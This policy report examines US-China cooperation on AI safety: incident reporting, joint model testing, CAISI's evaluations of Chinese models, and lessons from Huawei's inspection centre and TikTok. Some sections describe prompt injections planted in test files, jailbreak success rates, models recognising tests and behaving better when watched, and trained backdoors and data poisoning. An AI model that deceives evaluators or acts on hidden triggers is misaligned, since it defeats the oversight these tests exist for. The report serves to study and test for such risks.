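Relying only on reports from companies also leaves gaps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of about 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The authorities achieve this by taking reports from many sources, including pilots and air traffic controllers. No AI reporting system has comparable coverage.

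Voluntary reporting by companies looks quite different. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60 percent of the American companies, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. The American Security Project is a think tank whose AI programme argues that an American-led "open world" must win the AI race. It therefore has a reason to welcome this result, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a generous reading of a few reports.

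However, the study measured what companies tell the public, not what they tell regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited China's binding rules with giving Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators. In November 2025, the institute found no formal framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, although the company regularly published detailed accounts of attempts to misuse its Claude models. Chinese regulators may therefore have information about Chinese companies that nobody outside China can read, while much of what the US government knows about American companies is already online.

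### How the imbalance weakens a bargain

American negotiators can't easily bargain with reports that Chinese labs already read for free. Suppose a country loses 1 unit through embarrassment and exposure when it publishes a report, and gains 3 from reading the other country's report. If both publish, each has a net gain of 2. But if the Americans publish regardless, China gains 3 by not publishing and only 2 by publishing.

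The United States could threaten to stop publishing, but the threat would be hard to believe because American companies publish for the sake of their own customers, researchers and reputations, all of which would suffer if they stopped. American negotiators could instead offer material that companies have kept private, such as the jailbreaks that forum members exchange, but a rival could misuse it.

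A more modest trade might work better. Chinese regulators could share summaries of the incident reports they already hold, without company names, showing how many incidents of each type occurred and what fixed them. The US government would do the same with American reports. The two sides would first need to agree on common categories, the sort of protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues rated safest.

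Beijing also has a reason to be more open, because American officials who can't see how Chinese labs handle failures are likely to assume the worst and impose export controls. American companies have a reason to keep publishing even without a deal, because Americans are safer too if a Chinese lab fixes a dangerous flaw after reading an American report. Washington had a similar reason to share its nuclear locks.

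### Unofficial talks

In Track 2 dialogues, scientists and former officials can discuss these questions without committing their governments. They contribute expertise and some candour, and learn more about what the other side fears.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the resulting statements. One, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The next, from Beijing, set "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. A later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as one reason for including that area in their comparison. This effect on research is traceable,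 but an effect on government policy is much harder to find.

Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The project has produced three sets of reports on AI terminology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). These reports are useful groundwork because officials can easily misread each other when they use the same word for different things.

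The September 2026 agreement has two names for one dialogue and no public definition of an incident, which suggests that the work had not yet shaped official language. Sun claims only that such talks keep communication going and build a consensus among experts that can eventually support official negotiations.

Military affairs provide better evidence. The unofficial contacts that helped bring about General Milley's reassuring call in 2020 conveyed specific, urgent news. This gave an official something to act on, which a statement of shared principles rarely does.

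Experts have many possible topics for discussion. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, marking each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to understand how an AI system works.

That agreement may since have weakened on the American side. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. Two governments can also agree that unreliable AI is a problem much more easily than they can show each other where their own systems have failed.

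### Scientific reports and the United Nations

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the British government organised the first edition. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the May 2024 interim version, along with the EU and the UN. Because the report relies on published work, a government can contribute without revealing secrets. Rival governments also get the same description of the risks, which experts from both sides have examined.

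The latest edition has more than 100 authors. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao used its findings about cyberattacks and biological weapons to argue that AI safety should be on the agenda. The leaders did discuss AI, but alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model is a likelier reason than the report.

Voluntary company pledges are a slightly clearer sign of influence. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, China did not join the governments' statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety commitments. The same year, a think tank under China's industry ministry published its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed. Chinese officials may have been planning this anyway, but the idea of a written safety pledge still reached Chinese companies.

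In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended that the UN create an independent scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities and risks. The General Assembly acted on this recommendation in August 2025, creating a 40-member panel whose annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026.

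The United States is harder to influence. It led a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in 2024, with China as a co-sponsor, but in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members, consistent with Kratsios's opposition to global governance of AI. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments may try to skew scientific assessments to serve their interests. Even a panel free of such pressure would have to rely mostly on published evidence, and Chinese companies publish very little about their failures.

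## Joint testing of AI models

A government that can't read a rival's incident reports can still learn a lot by testing the rival's models. In joint testing, two or more countries evaluate AI models by agreed methods and compare the results. The United States and China had not announced a joint test by early December 2026. The closest equivalents are American evaluations of Chinese models, done without China's participation, and shared tests by an international network of government institutes that does not include China.

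### How a joint test works

Testers begin by choosing a risk that they all care about and can safely discuss. For the United States and China, unreliable AI might be a good start, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that officials and companies in both countries worry about it. Cyberattacks are a more urgent shared concern, but a good cyber test may itself be secret.

The testers then agree on the tasks, the settings and what counts as a pass. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the international network did this for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. One part of the exercise had 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. The tools were simulations, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. The rules for passing depended on the situation:

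- If a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent should refuse.
- If a user asks for something harmless but a file contains a planted instruction to send private data elsewhere, the agent should ignore the instruction. It fails if it obeys, and also if it refuses the harmless request.
- If a harmless request is easy to handle badly, such as posting several tweets of which one contains a password, the agent should leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

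Counting needless refusals as failures is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Next, the testers run the tasks on a common model. Singapore ran the main tests for the network, using its own software, and partner institutes read the agents' work in their own languages. Two other AI models also judged each result. The institutes calculated how often the human and AI judges disagreed about whether the agent had passed. American and Chinese testers would probably each insist on using their own computers, which is possible if the model is open-weight.

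The same model can score differently for mundane reasons, such as the prompt used. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt. It also reports a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. A joint American and British report two weeks later gives the model 24 percent on the same test. If two rivals got different results, they would have to change one setting at a time until they found the cause.

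Finally, the testers decide what to publish. The network's report describes its methods at length but identifies the tested models only as A and B. This spares developers embarrassment, though it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

### How much each side reveals

Joint tests can take four forms, which the table lists from the least to the most revealing.

| Form | What each side reveals | Closest existing example |
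|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | How it designs tests | Good practices published by the international network |
| Parallel runs on an open-weight model | How well it can test, but little about its own models | Separate British and American tests of GLM-5.2 |
| Exchanged results | What its own models can do | None between Washington and Beijing |
| Access to closed models | How protected or unreleased models behave | American and British tests of American models before release |

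Parallel runs, in which each government tests the same model separately, seem to give rivals the most benefit for the effort. Both governments can download the model, so neither has to trust the other's account of what it tested, and any disagreement about the score is only about the testing method.

The British and American tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of what such runs can establish. CAISI judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute agreed on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, and so about seven months behind the frontier. Two close allies with similar methods were likely to agree on most of this. The same results from a Chinese team would be much more persuasive in Beijing.

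### The international network's exercises

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since run three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second, early 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
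| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |
| Other named participants | Not part of the leading group | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models | Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B | Two open-weight models | For fraud and leaks, one closed and one open-weight model |
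| Languages | Several | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | For fraud and leaks, nine, including Mandarin |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, unsupported answers, multilingual ability | More than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | Fraud, leaks and cyberattacks by agents |

The pilot was mainly a trial of the process. Bucknall and colleagues note that the institutes used two existing testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The second exercise aimed to develop a better method for testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). In that exercise, models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm, and automated judges were more reliable in some languages than in others.

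Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that in the third exercise, agents sometimes leaked data during harmless tasks because they misjudged how sensitive the data was or who would see it. Human and automated judges also disagreed about some results, partly because people can differ on what a task requires. Such disagreement would be a greater problem for American and Chinese testers, whose governments have different ideas about which information is sensitive. The UK led a separate cyber strand, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

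China has never belonged to the network and appears in none of the three exercises. Yet 31 of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public test built by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the network already trusts some Chinese test design. The United States helped lead the pilot but is missing from the published lists for the second and third exercises. Singapore's institute counts nine partners in the third exercise, one more than the report names, so another member may have played a small part.

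By January 2026, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025, when it created CAISI. The network's new name describes a narrower job, improving measurements and leaving governments to decide what is safe. Since then, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. Members have also continued to work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data in customer service and office work.

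A group that only compares measurements should be easier for China to work with than one that sets policy. The American attitude is a larger obstacle. CAISI has itself been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

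### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025.

| Chinese models | What the evaluators used | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Eight capability benchmarks and questions on censorship | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
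| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Nine capability benchmarks, with tests of security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | One cyber benchmark and one simulated network | Well below the best American models |

The first evaluation was presented in the most political terms. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents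 built on the American models.

Critics made two fair complaints about CAISI's report. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI did not test DeepSeek's new V3.2. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. A model that strangers can easily misuse is dangerous, but in a different way from one that its maker has sabotaged, and Lutnick's warning about "relying on foreign AI" did not clearly distinguish between them.

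CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 shows why testers need to question models in more than one language. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English.

#### How far behind is DeepSeek V4?

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. To combine scores from several benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

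p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks explain most of the gap. The published scores support this objection. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in mathematics or science, and trailed by a point on another. It lost by 14 to 17 points on a cyber test, a programming test called PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and the cyber test and the puzzles were each the only benchmark in their field, so those two tests accounted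 for two fifths of the result. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the rest.

Brand and Lambert also argued that CAISI's simple setup underrates what models can do with the coding software that developers normally use. This may be true, but it applies to American models as well, so it's unclear which way it would move the gap. (The two writers disagree with each other about how close open models really are.)

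CAISI's report answers some of the likely objections. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. PortBench and the puzzle questions were not public, so developers had less chance to train on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, found that public benchmarks understated open models' lag by almost a factor of two, but it warned that poor hosting by outside companies could exaggerate the lag on private tests. CAISI avoided that problem by running the model on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

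Other measures mostly give smaller gaps. Epoch AI, an American research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In its longer data series, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The evidence for an American lead is strong, but an exact figure such as eight months depends heavily on which tests are included. A joint test would force the two sides to argue about that choice before they saw the scores.

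#### The 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's later reports are more useful to a Chinese reader because they include favorable results as well as unfavorable ones. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was acting as an agent. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Z.ai had published no results on security or safeguards, so outsiders, and possibly Z.ai, learned something new from CAISI's tests.

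UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in a hurry, before Moonshot had released the model's parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models.

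Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company. But the one success shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes break through a small, weakly defended network unaided once it has a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

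### The 1988 nuclear experiment

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, and American officials doubted that they could check Soviet compliance from abroad. Distant seismometers could record an explosion, but the strength of the signal depended partly on the local rock. The US government preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

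In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range. A Soviet team went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and an American team went to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for one on 14 September. Both sides measured both explosions so that they could compare their instruments. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, although relations between the superpowers were improving quickly anyway.

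Measuring the same thing with both sides' instruments also works well for AI. It is even easier with an open-weight model, because each team can test an identical copy in its own country. Testers can learn what a model does without seeing how its developer trained it, much as the 1988 teams learned the size of an explosion without needing the bomb's design.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. An explosion has one true yield, whereas a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. A model might also behave differently when inspectors are present, which a bomb can't do. And the scientists in 1988 had a treaty limit to measure against. Washington and Beijing have agreed no limit on AI models' capabilities, so they could use a joint test to measure how capable a model is but not to check whether anyone has broken a rule.

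### What can spoil a test

The most important tests can be the hardest to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks could leak secrets to a partner, because a good set of questions about making a weapon shows which steps experts consider difficult. CAISI keeps its biology questions private. It scores whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right.

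Rivals could each test the same open-weight model on private questions and exchange only the scores. Each could first publish a digital fingerprint of its questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. An outsider given the questions later could then confirm that nobody had swapped them. The fingerprint would not show whether the questions were good, so the two sides would still need to compare some harmless examples.

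Differences in effort are harder to detect. A tester who wants a low score can use a clumsy prompt or stop the model early, and it is hard to prove that this was deliberate. American officials may want Chinese models to look weak when praising American industry, and dangerous when asking for tighter controls. A Chinese tester might prefer a low score on cyberattacks if a high one would lead to sanctions. Each side could be allowed to try to improve on the other's score, with the higher one recorded. This would help because a model that succeeds under fair conditions has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon.

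Models can also distort test results by recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. A model that notices may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. Models can also mistake real conditions for a test, as in the incidents this year when Claude models treated the real internet as part of a simulation. Realistic tasks make a test harder to recognise but don't remove the problem, and a joint test with a fixed, well-known set of tasks would be especially easy to recognise.

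A rival could submit a different version of a closed model for testing than the one it uses. Even honest testing involves several versions. CAISI switched off some of the outer safeguards on American models to measure their full abilities, and the public can't use those versions. It tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its customers. Open-weight models largely solve this problem for the test itself, since both sides can check that they have the same file. Verification would still be needed to show that a government or company uses the same model elsewhere.

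### The exchange expected from Shenzhen

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By early December, neither government had announced such an exchange.

If joint testing happens, it will probably take the first and least revealing form, shared methods. Both the United States and China now have something to contribute. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to give selected partners access first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy,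 told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying such a release for safety reasons.

Two weeks is a short delay, and parameters can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. But officials could use the case to discuss a practical question, which is what a developer should check before a release it can't undo. CAISI has also published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI help improves what a person can do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, so Chinese testers could read it and send criticisms even if the official exchange never takes place.

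## Inspecting and isolating a rival's technology

A joint test shows how a model behaves on the day of the test. A country that installs a rival's equipment in its phone network or a rival's software on its office computers also has to worry about what the supplier might do later. The country can ban the product, or it can keep using it and restrict what the supplier can do through it. Britain restricted the Chinese company Huawei in this way for a decade. The United States spent years discussing a similar plan for the video app TikTok before forcing a change of ownership.

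### How to limit what a supplier can do

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler then turns it into a binary, the file that machines run, which is very hard to read. Inspectors therefore have to check both that the source code is sound and that the binary was compiled from it.

| Step | How it works | What it guards against | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Trusted engineers read the source code | Careless flaws and obvious backdoors (hidden ways in) | A planted flaw can look like an honest mistake |
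| Matching builds | The engineers compile the code themselves and compare the result with the installed software | A supplier that shows inspectors one program and ships another | The code may match and still be bad |
| Local operation | Vetted local staff run the product | Suppliers' employees who read data or change settings | Rare faults may still need the supplier's help |
| Control of updates | The user checks each update before installing it | A safe product that turns harmful overnight | Security fixes arrive late, and the supplier can stop sending them |
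| Limits on data | Data stays on local servers, and the network blocks other connections | Spying | The product can still give bad or slanted results |

Code review is worth little without a matching build, and both checks have to start again with every update.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, employed its staff and paid for it. In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether such a centre could be independent, and recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

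The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected that idea in the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to the code. For protection, Darroch instead proposed that GCHQ lead the selection of senior staff and that a GCHQ official chair a new oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

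All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. Accountants from Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine and wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least every two years. The centre had few staff for this task, with 30 at the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* and 39 at the end of 2020.

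In its 2016 and 2017 conclusions, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied with the centre's assurance that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks. Its *Annual Report 2018* was the first to give only "limited assurance", and the *Annual Report 2019* and *Annual Report 2020* repeated that judgement. The *Annual Report 2021* recorded better repairs but no general improvement in quality.

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Main findings |
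|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Huawei resent all its source code after earlier deliveries proved incomplete; one of four trial products had a repeatable build |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited progress; critical flaws in fixed-line access equipment |
| 2020 | 24 | Matching builds for eight products; Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported |

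The board limited its assurance partly because nobody could show that the reviewed code was the code running in British networks. Huawei had originally sent the centre only part of its source code. When it resent every package in 2017, each contained more code than before, so earlier reviews had been incomplete.

Matching the builds was harder still. Huawei's build computers held leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. The one product with a repeatable build in 2018 was unusable in Britain because it depended on software versions that the operators didn't have. By 2019 the NCSC considered matching impractical on any useful scale until Huawei rebuilt its process from scratch.

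The code was also poor. The vulnerabilities found in 2018 included default passwords and errors that an outsider could use to crash equipment. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. This is only partly reassuring, since an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and a planted flaw would be hard to identify among several hundred accidental ones.

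Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board replied that this was so far only a budget for unspecified activities. Still, by the end of 2020 Huawei and the operators had dealt with about half of the many circuit boards that ran an obsolete operating system. Another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life.

The centre also depended on the company it was inspecting. In 2020 Huawei fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The board found that the late deliveries had done no harm, but a less cooperative supplier could have obstructed inspections in the same ways.

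The NCSC argued that finding so many problems showed the system "working properly". That is fair, because British operators learned where their equipment was weak and could build their networks to limit the damage. However, the centre was much better at finding defects than at getting Huawei to stop producing them.

### From inspection to removal

In January 2020 the UK government restricted high-risk suppliers without banning them. *Factsheet 5* explains that the government excluded them from the most sensitive parts of 5G and full-fibre networks and capped their share of the rest at 35 percent. Inspection would continue alongside these restrictions.

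American sanctions disrupted this plan four months later. Under the new rules, Huawei could not obtain chips of its own design made with American technology unless the US government granted a licence. The rules also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to Banbury, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was on the American sanctions list.

The NCSC concluded that its safeguards could no longer work as planned. Huawei would have to fit generic chips into old designs, or make chips without American tools, which the agency called "a truly Herculean task". Inspectors would then face unfamiliar products built in a hurry with untested tools.

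In July 2020 the UK government told operators not to buy Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre moved to a separate company not covered by the sanctions so that it could keep checking the older equipment. In 2022, legal notices to 35 operators made the removal binding (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

American officials had urged Britain for years to exclude Huawei, so the technical advice may have made a politically convenient decision easier. But the advice was sound, because inspection requires a cooperative supplier and a product that changes little, and the sanctions threatened both. Decoupling between the United States and China thus took away the safeguard that had let Britain, a third country, use Chinese technology.

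Removal of Huawei equipment has been slow. BT missed an end-of-2023 deadline for its core network (ITPro, *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*). Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, reports to ministers on operators' progress, but it said in April 2026 that it held no list of breaches (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). In January 2026, Tarre reported an analyst's view that the replacement work had left London's 5G behind that of other British cities (*Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*).

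### TikTok's plan and its new owners

While the Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, American officials mainly feared that Beijing might obtain Americans' data or secretly influence which videos they saw. TikTok offered to store American data on servers run by Oracle, an American company, and to let Oracle review its code. Officials held dozens of meetings about the proposal over more than two years and considered scores of drafts, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment.

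Local storage helps protect user data, but foreign influence over which videos users see is harder to rule out. A recommendation algorithm makes many small choices, and a slight bias in them might look like popular taste. The Justice Department told the court that TikTok's code had two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. Programmers would have changed much of the code by then.

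In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. A valid sale had to end working ties between the two businesses, including cooperation on the algorithm, according to the legal database Midpage. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law that December, in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg with Judge Srinivasan concurring. The judges deferred to officials who thought Oracle's safeguards were insufficient, and accepted that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize", as the think tank AEI reported.

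China had vowed to block any sale of the algorithm, and TikTok's lawyers said rebuilding it under the law's restrictions was "not remotely feasible", according to CBS News. The two governments settled on a joint venture, which took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 percent, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own nearly a third, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported when the parties signed. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent and may appoint one of seven directors.

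Fortune (2026) observed that the result looks a lot like what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. American data sits on Oracle's servers, and the venture reviews the code and retrains the algorithm on American data only. The important change is that a board with an American majority now controls the app and can refuse pressure from Beijing. Under the old plan, ByteDance would have kept control, and Oracle would have had to notice the effects of any such pressure.

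Some ties to ByteDance remain. It is still the largest single shareholder, and Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) notes that it was not fully clear who owns the algorithm. TikTok's existing American companies also kept the advertising and shopping business. Retraining an algorithm changes what it has learned about users but would not fix any flaws in the underlying code.

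In July 2026 the Justice Department decided that federal employees could again install TikTok on government devices, despite a 2022 law banning it. One senator objected, as reported in *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'* (Combs, 2026). Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt pointed out that the law is still in force and covers any successor app from ByteDance or a company it owns, and that Americans are still using the same app. Experts quoted in *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, said the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics.

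They are right about ownership, but ownership is a security question, because an owner can change what an app does after inspectors have checked it. The American case is weaker on the new owners' safeguards, which the public has to take on trust. An annual public report like the British board's would help.

### Running Chinese AI models on local machines

An open-weight model is easier to isolate than a phone network. A company can download the parameters, compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one and run the model on a computer with no internet connection. The company's questions and documents then never reach China. The developer can't switch the model off or alter it, because the file changes only when the user replaces it. Renting the model from an American host also keeps data away from the Chinese developer, although the host can see that data.

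Most of the steps that gave Britain trouble are simple for a model run locally, but code review is almost impossible because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and predict what it will do. Local users therefore still face hidden behaviour and insecure output.

Researchers have shown that a model can be trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. The backdoor only made a model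 produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. But it suggests that an outsider could tamper with a model without its developer's knowledge, whatever country the developer is in.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *f* of prompts, the chance that *n* random tests reveal it is

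1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million triggers bad behavior, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. The tester would need some three million tests to raise that chance to 95 percent, and an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that no tester would think of.

Microsoft researchers published a more direct method in February 2026. Their scanner searches a model's files for signs of a trigger, so it works on open-weight models but not on a service that hides its parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that makes the model write insecure code would probably be harder to catch, because such code can take many forms.

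Insecure output is the better-documented problem. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines and reported in November 2025 that 19 percent of the model's code had vulnerabilities under normal conditions. This rose to 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line than deliberate sabotage. Vulnerable code is much the same problem for a customer in either case, as Huawei's defects were for British operators. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were unusually likely to follow planted instructions also applies to local copies, though the newer GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks well.

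Users can reduce these risks by treating a model's output like the work of an unknown contractor. They can scan the code it writes with separate tools, deny the model access to passwords and require a person's approval before it changes anything important. Agents need particular care, because a model that can send emails can leak data even if it runs on the user's own computers.

#### What governments have banned

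Many governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025, mostly because its app and website send data to China. Taiwan and Australia barred its services from government systems early in the year, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the app. The Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning in July but exempted open models that an organisation runs locally, provided they can be fully examined and do not connect to DeepSeek's servers.

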